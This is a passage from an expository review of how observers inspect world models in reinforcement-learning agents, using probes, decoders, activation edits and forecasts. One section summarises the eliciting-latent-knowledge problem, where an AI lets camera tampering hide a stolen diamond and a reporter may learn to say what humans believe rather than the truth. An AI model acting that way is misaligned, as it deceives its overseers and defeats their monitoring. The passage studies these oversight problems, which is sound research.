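DIAMOND shows the difference, although it is a whole world model rather than a decoder for another model's latent states. Its diffusion model can produce a frame in one denoising step or in several. Alonso and colleagues explain that the best single-step prediction is the average of all the possible frames, while several steps move the frame towards one of them. In the game Boxing, the agent controls the white player, and its opponent, the black player, moves unpredictably. One step produced a sharp white player and a blurred black one. Several steps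 made both players sharp, but the black player's position was a guess.

An observer with a diffusion decoder could therefore decode each latent state twice, once with all the denoising steps and once with a single step. A detail that is sharp in the finished picture but blurred in the single-step version is at least partly a guess. A very small object may not appear in the single-step version at all, because averaging it over thousands of possible positions makes it indistinguishable from the background.

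A model is sometimes right to invent an object. From one frame of the game Kung Fu Master that showed only the player, IRIS generated different numbers and types of enemies in four rollouts. A good model should do this, because the frame contained no information about who would come next. Inventing an object is a fault when the real one is in view or was a moment before. Alonso and colleagues also trained their model on the shooting game *Counter-Strike*, and found that when a player walked up to a wall, the model could lose information about the situation and generate a new weapon or a different part of the map.

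An invented object affects the agent only if the policy or the world model uses the image that contains it. DIAMOND feeds each generated frame to the policy and uses it to predict the next one, so an invented enemy becomes part of the rest of the rollout and the policy reacts to it. A decoder added to Dreamer has no such influence. If it draws a ball that the latent state lacks, the observer sees the ball but the policy doesn't respond to it.

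## How can one tell which part is at fault?

A mismatch between a decoded frame and the real scene doesn't by itself show which network caused it. A match can also mislead, because a decoder can draw an object that the latent state doesn't contain. An observer therefore has to check the latent state as well as the frame.

### Four cases

Suppose that a child is standing in front of a delivery robot. The child may or may not be in the robot's latent state, and may or may not be in the decoded frame:

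| | Child in the frame | No child in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Child in the latent state | The picture is right, though the policy may still ignore the child. | The decoder is at fault. The observer may stop a robot that was about to avoid the child. |
| No child in the latent state | The decoder has drawn a child from habit or by guesswork. The observer wrongly expects the robot to avoid the child. | The robot has lost the child. The empty frame warns anyone who knows that the child is there. |

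The most dangerous case is when the decoded frame shows a child who is missing from the latent state, because the observer sees no reason to step in. A plain decoder should rarely add a child, because a child could be anywhere, but it might add a bollard that stood outside the same door in every training image. A generative decoder could add either.

The child can disappear at three points. The encoder may not record the child, often because leaving out small objects adds little to the training loss. The encoder may record the child, but the dynamics model may then drop it from the predicted states. Or the decoder may fail to draw a child that is still in the latent state. A better decoder fixes only the last fault, and training the dynamics model further doesn't fix the first.

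### Probing the encoder's output

To check the encoder, the observer freezes the world model, trains a probe on some recordings to predict the child's position from posterior states, and tests it on the rest. The recordings must include the child's true position, which is easy to get in a simulator.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this for IRIS and DIAMOND, using 10,000 frames per game and true positions from the Atari console's memory. The scores for Breakout are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

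| Input to the linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |

Both world models contain information about the ball, but the probes don't locate it precisely. A horizontal $R^2$ of 0.85 leaves a typical error of 39 per cent of the standard deviation of the ball's position. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across a 64-pixel frame, the error would be about 7 pixels horizontally and 12 vertically. Even the horizontal score may overstate how well the models represent the ball, because a skilled player keeps the paddle under it, and a probe could partly infer the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's.

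A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. A linear probe on the raw pixels did worse than guessing the average, even though the frames must contain the ball's position, since both world models got it from them. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, likewise warns against treating a score below the threshold as such proof. An observer should try a more flexible probe before blaming the encoder. Zhang's nonlinear probes raised the horizontal score to 0.91 for both models.

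A successful probe shows only that the latent state contains the fact the probe was trained to read. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three kinds of world model on simple control tasks. In most conditions, the error for positions was at most 7 per cent of the error from a probe trained on shuffled answers, while for velocities it ranged from 3 to 22 per cent. Someone who checked a robot's latent state only for a cyclist's position could miss that it barely recorded the cyclist's speed.

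The observer should also run the probe over whole episodes. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes pictures decoded from the frozen latent states of Dreamer and R2-Dreamer in which an important object appeared at one step and faded or vanished later, although the scene hadn't changed. The team trained the decoder afterwards, so it could be partly at fault, and a probe would help to show whether it was.

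If the encoder is at fault, adding a training target can help. In one of Vakalis's environments, the model could learn a hidden quantity only by tracking how a signal varied over time, which would have reduced its training loss by only about 0.3 per cent. The probes found no trace of the quantity anywhere in the model. When Vakalis added an output trained to predict the quantity, the model learned it with the same data and the same number of training steps.

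### The same probe on imagined states

A probe's accuracy on posterior states doesn't measure the accuracy of the dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner that used the exact simulator as its model and read the true state directly. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, the planner earned less reward, but probes on the encoded states still scored a perfect 1. To test the dynamics model, the observer has to apply the probe to prior states.

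Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, did so in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a Dreamer-style world model on 96,000 frames of expert driving, together with a probe that detects obstacles. The probe's error was part of the training loss, so training pushed this encoder more than usual to record obstacles.

The team then took 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They applied the probe at the moment the car met the obstacle, used the dynamics model to predict 15 more steps from the car's planned actions, and applied the same probe to the predicted states. They measured the result with the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random state with an obstacle higher than a random state without one (0.5 for guessing).

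| State | AUC | Average gap between the probe's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| 1 step imagined | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

Kwon and colleagues blame mainly the dynamics model, because they use the same probe throughout. They acknowledge that the probe learned from posterior states and may fit prior states badly, but argue that a fixed mismatch would cause a drop at the first step but no further decline. This argument is only suggestive, because the mismatch could also grow as a rollout drifts away from the states the probe was trained on.

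Another weakness of the comparison is that the posterior score comes from the start of the rollout. By step 15 the car may have moved so far that the obstacle is leaving its view, and then even a good model's obstacle signal might fade. Applying the probe to posterior states from the same later moments would show how much of the decline is a fault. The results also come from a single training run.

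The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the planner received their coordinates, but none of nine in the test without them. For the second test, the team had also removed the evasive steering routines that the car needed to avoid obstacles, so the collisions don't show that the fading signal was the cause.

### Why a second probe helps

Training a new probe on the predicted states deals with the mismatch and can change the result completely. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the features of hidden parts of a clip, on rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball. A probe on the encoder's features detected a ball in plain view every time, even with a radius of only 4 pixels, and could still tell what was in the box 3.5 seconds after it closed. On the predictor's output, the encoder's probe found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes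 about half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output could tell these scenes from ones with an empty box at least 99 per cent of the time.

So the predictor's output still contained information about the ball, but not in the form that the encoder uses for a ball in that place. Whether this counts as losing the ball depends on which component uses the output next. Dreamer's actor applies the same weights to posterior and prior states, so it might fail to pick up the information, as the old probe did. An observer should therefore use both probes. If only the new one succeeds, the information has changed form, and if both fail, the dynamics model has probably lost it.

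A different network can also be at fault when the scene changes. When Xie and Alanwar used video of a real hand closing over a coin, the encoder itself lost information about the coin. A probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 89 per cent while the hand was open to 56 to 59 per cent, close to guessing, once it had closed.

### Does the model's own uncertainty give a warning?

Probes need labelled examples. A common way to look for a world model's errors without labels is to train several copies of its dynamics predictor, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their predictions disagree. In the CARLA study, disagreement among five copies was little better than chance at distinguishing scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one, with an AUC of 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after 15, apparently because the copies all lost the obstacle in the same way.

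In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in Dreamer-type models trained on four control tasks, with five training runs each. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar situations, and in both cases the predicted body positions moved increasingly far from the true ones. Disagreement between the copies stayed low in rollouts from familiar situations. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, it started high but quickly fell to the same level. The imagined states seemed to drift back towards situations familiar from training, where the copies agree whether or not the real robot would be there. Low disagreement late in a rollout is therefore no reason to trust the imagined states.

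### Moving the latent state

A probe can read a fact that the rest of the model ignores. To find out whether the model uses it, the observer changes the fact in the latent state and watches the predictions. A linear probe makes this easy, because its weights point in the direction in which the latent state changes as, say, the ball moves to the right. Zhang shifted IRIS's internal state $h$ along that direction,

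$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The larger the shift, the more the predicted next frame changed, with correlations of about 0.97. A shift of 40 along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the same shift along the ball's.

Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. The evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest. A large enough push in almost any direction would disturb the predictions, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions. The measure also records how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the right. The paddle may have had a larger effect because it is bigger than the ball.

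A stricter test would shift the state by the amount the probe equates with ten pixels, decode the next frame, and check that the ball has moved about ten pixels and nothing else has moved. The same kind of edit can test the policy. If moving the child to the left in the latent state makes the robot steer right, the policy is using the child's position.

### Removing the object from the input

An observer can test the encoder without a probe by painting only the child out of the camera images and comparing the robot's actions before and after. If the actions change more than they do when a patch of empty floor is painted over in the same way, information about the child must be reaching the policy through the encoder. A decoded frame that omits the child would then point to a fault in the decoder.

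The edit has to remove the child from every frame in which it appears. A recurrent memory may still hold information about the child from a second ago, so editing only the latest image could leave the action unchanged. The child also has to matter in the scene, since a robot that detects a child standing well out of its way doesn't need to act differently. An unchanged action is therefore harder to interpret than a changed one.

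Zhang tried a version of this on IRIS, replacing each of a frame's 16 tokens in turn. The token covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking was nearly the same whether Zhang substituted zeros, an average or a random token, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one kind of edit. But this method ranks tokens by their effect on the whole predicted picture. A token containing the ball might barely change the picture yet have a large effect on which action is right, so an observer interested in behaviour should measure the effect on the action, as the R2-Dreamer team did when they covered parts of the image.

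### Comparing the reward and value with the picture

The reward head, the critic and the decoder all take the same latent state as input, so a disagreement between them can help locate the fault. If the decoded corridor is empty but the predicted reward drops sharply, the latent state may contain an obstacle that the decoder left out. If the decoded image shows the robot hitting a child and the predicted reward doesn't fall, the fault lies in the reward head or the reward function used to train it, not in the decoder.

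Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the picture and the reward will usually agree even when the latent state is wrong. Berger and colleagues ran imagined action sequences in the simulator and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. Predictions one step ahead of a fresh observation were accurate, but longer rollouts systematically overestimated the reward. These rollouts drifted towards familiar states, and the agent was often doing well in those states. An observer could then see a picture of a robot walking smoothly and a high predicted reward when the real robot would have fallen over.

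The value estimate can also be right when the latent state lacks most of what matters in the scene, because a model can predict one number correctly without separately representing the quantities that determine it. Vakalis trained a Dreamer-style model on scenes governed by four hidden quantities. A probe recovered these quantities with an $R^2$ of only 0.10 when the model had to predict a single value that combined them, compared with 0.765 when the model had to predict all four.

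### Carrying out the plan

The most direct test is to let the agent act and compare what happens with what its model predicted. Comparing pictures, or descriptions as in the Somniloquy study, can't separate errors in the world model from errors in the decoder or translator. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by comparing latent states. They predict $H$ steps ahead to get $\hat z_H$, carry out the same actions, encode the real observations to get $z_H$, and compute

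$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H),$$

which they call latent rollout consistency. A model whose predictions always match scores 100 per cent. An encoder that recorded almost nothing could also score well, because its states would be easy to predict, so the measure has to go together with a probe.

They applied it to DreamerV3, to TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned latent model and has no decoder, and to LeWM, which learns only to predict its own latent states. The tasks were deliberately simple, and each result averages four training runs. Agents often earned high rewards even when their predictions were poor. In CartPole, where the agent swings a pole upright and balances it on a cart, TD-MPC2 earned 878 points when given the true positions and speeds, with 83.4 per cent consistency after 30 steps. A version given one image and the true speeds earned 865 points with 5.0 per cent consistency.

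An agent can act well despite bad predictions because its other parts make up for them. When the team removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone, versions with accurate predictions did as well as before, but those that had learned CartPole and Pendulum from images did much worse. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent's imagined future is accurate, even in tasks this simple. The study doesn't show that all world models have this problem. Its tasks are also deterministic, so it leaves open how the measure should treat a world with several possible futures.

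*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better-looking predictions lead to better decisions. In its system, a policy proposes several plans, a video model predicts the result of each, and a chooser picks one. The agent carries out the chosen plan and repeats the process. One task was to identify a partly hidden object by moving around it. A vision-language model succeeded in 50.3 per cent of episodes on its own and in 58.3 per cent with the video generator Wan2.1. Training the generator further on videos labelled with the camera's movements raised this to 62.6 per cent.

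Across models, success depended more on how closely the predicted views matched the real result of an action than on how attractive the images were. Zhang and colleagues report that generators in unfamiliar places sometimes produced plausible scenes that didn't reflect the action, which misled the planner. With a robot arm, the best video model raised the vision-language policy's success only from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, or four more episodes out of 200. The predictions still had some use, since they raised a weaker policy's success from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent.

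Their navigation task shows that the fault can lie in the component that evaluates the predicted views. With the same video model, the agent reached its goal in 45.1 per cent of episodes when a vision-language model chose among the views, and in 48.6 per cent when a simple measure of similarity to the goal image was used instead.

An observer who runs this kind of test on a physical robot has to let the robot act, even though the inspection was meant to make its actions safe. The test is safest in a simulator or on the first few harmless steps of a plan.

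### When the agent knows more than the frame shows

A latent state can contain a great deal that no camera image shows. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a navigation robot that, before each action, predicts a latent state of the scene a moment ahead. They then trained decoders to recover distances, object types and the 3D layout of occupied space from a single predicted state. The decoders did this more accurately than standard vision networks could from the *real* future image, although the team had not trained the robot to predict the layout.

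This becomes a safety problem when the hidden part would change an observer's judgement. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, analyses the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge which forecasts look good, and the AI carries out the best one. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others produce forecasts that look the same, but let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that is no longer there.

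No network is at fault here. A decoder trained on camera images learns to show what the camera would show, so the room's contents affect the picture only if they affect the camera. If the thief fools the camera perfectly, the correct picture still shows the diamond, and comparing it with the real video afterwards would reveal no error.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor may still contain information about the theft, because it had to work out that someone would tamper with the camera in order to predict the video. A cruder predictor, however, might forecast a diamond only because the camera has always shown one. Where the information does exist, an observer would want to extract it with a *reporter*, a network that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

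The obvious way to train a reporter, using situations so simple that people are sure of the answer, can't distinguish between two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, and if people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better. If the thief takes the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

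The report goes through a series of remedies and looks for a case in which each would fail:

| Remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Install more cameras and sensors | A sufficiently capable system might fool them all |
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results | The reporter could learn to spot every trick a person might think of, and still miss one that no person would understand |
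| Use AI to help people understand more | This might take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| Have people adopt the most predictive model that training can find | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | The training questions may be so easy that simulating a person is faster |
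| Penalise reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's calculation, where the video is | What a person will believe may be settled before what really happens |
| Penalise reporters that would also work with other predictors | A human simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and answer nonsense for any other |

The objection about the end of the calculation is less obvious than the others. Suppose the thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to take it. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A penalty meant to favour the direct translator would then favour a reporter that stops early and gives the wrong answer.

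Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, especially combined with a penalty for inconsistent answers. Suppose two situations are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If a reporter finds tampering only where people could see it, the inconsistency reveals that it is a human simulator. To keep its answers consistent, a human simulator would have to check many other situations before each answer, which would slow it down.

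The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the difference between two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator would give the same answer in both. But a reporter could also earn the reward without being truthful, by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature of the vault.

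One can object that this thought experiment sets too strict a standard. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can conceive of one case in which it fails, and their cases assume that the predictor and the human both reason with tidy networks of probabilities. They reply that real systems will be messier, which is unlikely to make honest reporters easier to train, and that a method that works only for today's systems could fail suddenly with more capable ones. They also consider it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. Their argument shows that a reporter that passes every check people can make might still be wrong, but not how likely that is.

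Part of the problem can be solved in practice for an agent in a simulator, because the simulator records where the diamond is, whatever the camera shows. A developer can stage scenes with a covered lens or a fake diamond and train the probe on the truth. A human simulator, meaning a probe that reports what a person would believe from the camera, would get these scenes wrong. Like having a person operate the vault, this method covers only the tricks that someone thought to stage. The developer can at least measure that weakness by leaving one kind of trick, such as a looped recording, out of the training data and checking whether the probe still reports that the diamond is gone.

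## Is a model-based agent easier to read than a model-free one?

A model-based agent is easier to start reading because one part of it is trained specifically to predict outcomes, so an observer knows where those predictions are and can display them straight away. With a model-free agent, the observer has its actions, its value estimates and its *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The activations may also contain predictions of outcomes, but the observer has to find them first.

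This is a claim about access. It doesn't imply that model-free agents expect nothing, or that the displayed future explains the action.

### Forecasting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the model-based agents' advantage in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. They tested four agents. MuZero and Thinker planned with a world model, and Thinker learned for itself how to use its model. IMPALA and DRC were model-free. DRC is a recurrent network that repeats its internal computation several times before each move.

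For each agent, a separate network learned to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given the current state and action, the predictor for MuZero was correct 40 per cent of the time, rising to 87 per cent when it also received the most visited line from MuZero's search. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

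The comparison favours the planners partly because MuZero's line lists the intended actions directly. DRC's predictor had to learn from 50,000 examples how to interpret thousands of activations, so a modest gain doesn't show that DRC had no plan.

In another test, the team painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. DRC's and IMPALA's activations didn't help, probably because the agents' training didn't encourage them to record the colour. The planners' predicted boards did help, but only because the team had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board. MuZero's usual training would encourage recording the colour no more than DRC's does. The extra training target didn't harm play, much as adding a decoder had little effect on MuZero's strength. Designers can therefore train a world model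 to record things that don't affect the reward, within limits. When the team shrank the model, the blue square vanished from its predictions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that DRC stores a plan. They expected the network to record planned moves square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours and each of DRC's layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

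Linear probes trained on 3,000 episodes used the agent's activations to predict what it would go on to do. A probe that reads one square has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes that received the board instead of the activations. When their predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

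The team then edited the plan in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate arrow to those at the start of the long route. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random edits of similar size. DRC's plan therefore affects its actions, unlike the decoded rollout of a deployed Dreamer, which is not designed to use the rollout when choosing actions.

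These were simple handmade levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard ones and a more precise edit:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at a square and $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction. The edit raises the probe's score, $p \cdot h$, to at least $\alpha$ while changing $h$ as little as possible.

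| What the probe reads | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that changed the move as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Future direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Future direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |

The box probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits made with it often failed when they would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when an edit only had to redirect the box in any one of the three other directions without obviously trapping it. The agent probe shows that a probe can predict moves fairly well even when edits made with it rarely change them.

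The plans also help explain why DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward. The plan at the start of a circle was worse than at comparable moments in other episodes (an F1 of 51 per cent against 68 per cent), and it improved 60 per cent faster during the circle. When the team forced the agent to wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have been circling to gain time to compute, which an observer couldn't have learned from its moves alone.

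### Reading the plan without probes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then showed that an observer of this agent hardly needs probes. They inspected all 96 of its *channels* by hand. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

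Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 channels as carrying the plan and couldn't interpret 21 others. Erasing the memory in the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it in the 37 non-plan channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the plan channels. Edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for edits using the earlier probe, under the more generous count. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

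The network's weights contain part of a transition model. They extend a route by one square in the direction of a move, and they place negative values at walls to cut off impossible routes. But the network has no separate model that an observer could run forward with a different action.

It also shows less about rejected options than a search tree does. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each competing plan and didn't find one, though the team had low confidence in that negative result. In 2025 the same team found that two equally good routes can appear together until the stronger suppresses the weaker. A route's strength doesn't measure predicted reward, so an observer may see the rejected route but not what the agent expected from it.

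All this took several studies of one type of small network in a game that suits the method. The researchers knew where to look because Sokoban is played on squares, and anyone can work out from its rules what a planned push will do. Someone who could read a kitchen robot's planned arm movements couldn't tell from them whether a glass will break. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in Mini PacMan, but they did not establish whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

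### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style chess engine whose 109-million-parameter policy network plays well even without search. On its own, the network uses no explicit model, but it isn't a purely model-free case because it learned to imitate the results of tree searches.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela represents the player's second move when choosing the first. They guessed that it would store information about a future move on the squares involved. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500.

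Their main method was *activation patching*. They altered a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's computation for the original. Doing this in a middle layer, for the square where the second move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also predict the second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

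These probes learned the *correct* continuation in puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues point out that if the network were looking ahead along some other line, this would be hard to show without already knowing the line. An observer trying to catch a bad plan doesn't know the line in advance, whereas a search tree lists it along with the others.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a chess network, though the fourth was near the limit of what a probe could read. The network also takes account of alternative lines. Disrupting the second move of one line often made it favour the other. However, the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. One component mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the moved piece, and much less in other puzzles. A probe that works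 well on sacrifices may therefore miss a quiet plan.

A correct plan in the network doesn't guarantee a correct move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activations into the network's move-choosing stage to see which move they would produce. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer's activations gave the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present, and a probe could still read the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

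Late layers seem to favour safe play, and most of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Someone who read only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's original move. In an AlphaZero-type engine, a fixed rule turns visit counts into a move, so no later layer can change the result of the search. Given enough search, the full Leela engine found the winning moves.

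### Learning expectations from behaviour

An observer can also learn something about a model-free agent's expectations without finding a plan in its network. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) varies one detail of a situation in Crafter while holding the rest fixed, and records how the value estimate changes. It found that a model-free agent's value function reflected the conditions for collecting a diamond and the effect of food and water on health. But a rise in value shows only that the agent predicts more reward, not which events will produce it.

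*Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out a theorem by Richens and Everitt that goes further. Suppose an agent chooses between treatment B, which cures half of all patients, and treatment A, which cures patients who have a certain gene with probability $p$ and cures no one else. An experimenter sets the share of patients with the gene to $\alpha$, tells the agent this share, and raises it until the agent switches to A. A perfect agent switches when $\alpha p = 0.5$, so an agent that switches at $\alpha = 0.625$ is acting as if $p = 0.8$.

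The theorem extends this to almost all environments of a certain formal type. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under every such change, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its goal, and the model is exact if the agent is perfect. Competent model-free agents therefore have expectations in this sense, but extracting them could take an enormous number of controlled changes. The result would also be a general model of the environment rather than the agent's plan for the next ten seconds.

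### Forecasting a policy with an outside model

An observer can get pictures of a model-free agent's future without reading its network by training a separate world model and running the policy inside it. Chung and colleagues did this for DRC and IMPALA, and the resulting forecasts of the next five actions and of the blue square were better than those based on the planners' own plans.

That world model was nearly perfect. The team then made prediction harder by shrinking the model, making some of the agent's actions fail at random, or misreporting the agent's position. These changes generally hurt action forecasts based on the outside model more than those based on the planners' plans. A planner acts on its own flawed search, so the search still helps predict its actions. A model-free policy that receives a flawed imagined board may do something it would never do on the real one. For forecasts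 about the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

In robotics, the outside model is often a video generator. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, describe how researchers use video models to evaluate robot policies without the expense of physical trials. They warn that these models sometimes make objects appear, disappear or deform impossibly.

DREAMSTEER uses an external world model to choose actions as well as to forecast them. Five of its 13 candidates come from the robot's policy, and the other eight are fixed movements, such as moving up or opening the gripper. Success on unfamiliar objects fell from 66.25 to 42.5 per cent when only the policy's candidates were used, which means that much of the improvement depended on movements the policy hadn't proposed. Each decision took about 13 seconds, although running the candidates in parallel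 would shorten that.

A forecast of this kind shows what the outside model predicts will follow from the policy's actions, not what the policy itself predicts, if it predicts anything. Cui and colleagues consider it a strength that the world model is separate from the policy, because their model learned from failures and human-hand data as well as robot demonstrations and may predict well for objects that the policy handles badly. If the model predicts that the arm will knock over a bottle, an observer can stop the arm. But the forecast can't show whether the policy mistook the bottle for something else or failed to detect it.

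Dreamer's decoded rollout also shows a policy running inside a world model, but Dreamer's actor learned from that model's predictions and takes its latent states as input. An error in the model may therefore explain a bad habit in the policy, which an error in an outside model can't. Because the policy and the forecast rely on the same latent states, an object that Dreamer's encoder fails to encode is missing from both, whereas an outside model might still predict it.

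### Five points of comparison

| | Decoded rollout (Dreamer) | Search tree (MuZero) | Plan read from a model-free network | Outside world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Low, as the decoder comes with the agent | Low for actions and values, higher for pictures | High, and partly repeated for each new kind of agent | High once, then low for each policy |
| What it shows | Predicted scenes and rewards | Chosen and rejected actions with their values | Intended moves, but rarely what they lead to | Predicted scenes after the policy's actions |
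| Does it drive the action? | Only through earlier training | Yes | Often, but later layers can override it | No, unless the system uses it to choose |
| How errors show | Often as a normal-looking scene that later proves wrong | As impossible moves or sudden changes in value | As broken routes, or actions that depart from the plan | As a mismatch with later camera images |
| Cost to performance | None for viewing | Little for adding a decoder | None for reading | None for viewing, but a delay if it chooses actions |

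World action models don't fit in one column, because whether their predicted video influences the action depends on the design.

The last row leaves out any performance lost by choosing a model-based agent. The results in Sokoban are mixed. Bush and colleagues note that DRC outperforms MuZero there, but the best player in Chung and colleagues' comparison was Thinker, which has a world model.

### Easier to oversee, or easier to believe?

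People who favour explicit models have three arguments besides convenience. A search tree records the actions the agent rejected, and nobody has read these as fully from DRC or Leela. Designers can train a world model to predict things that people care about but that don't affect the reward. A program can search the predictions for known kinds of error, as in Lam and colleagues' strategy game.

However, a picture can reassure people whether or not it is accurate. A decoded image of a corridor can look complete even when it leaves out a child who is there. Singh and colleagues found that generated pictures raised people's reported trust in a robot even when it was failing. An arrow diagram from a Sokoban probe is less likely to have this effect, because nobody would mistake it for a view of the world.

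To read a plan from DRC, a model-free agent, researchers had to state what they were looking for, measure how often the probe was right and test whether editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour. A model-based agent's decoder produces a picture without any of these steps. This is quicker, but much of the work it saves would have tested the reading, so an observer who skips that work has less reason to believe the result.

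The explicit model still seems the better starting point, particularly when the agent searches before it acts, because the observer can run the same tests on it and knows where to begin. It is less certain how well people could use it to predict the agent. The 87 per cent result with MuZero's plans came from a neural network trained on 50,000 examples, and Chung and colleagues didn't test whether a person given the same plans would predict the agent better or only feel more confident.
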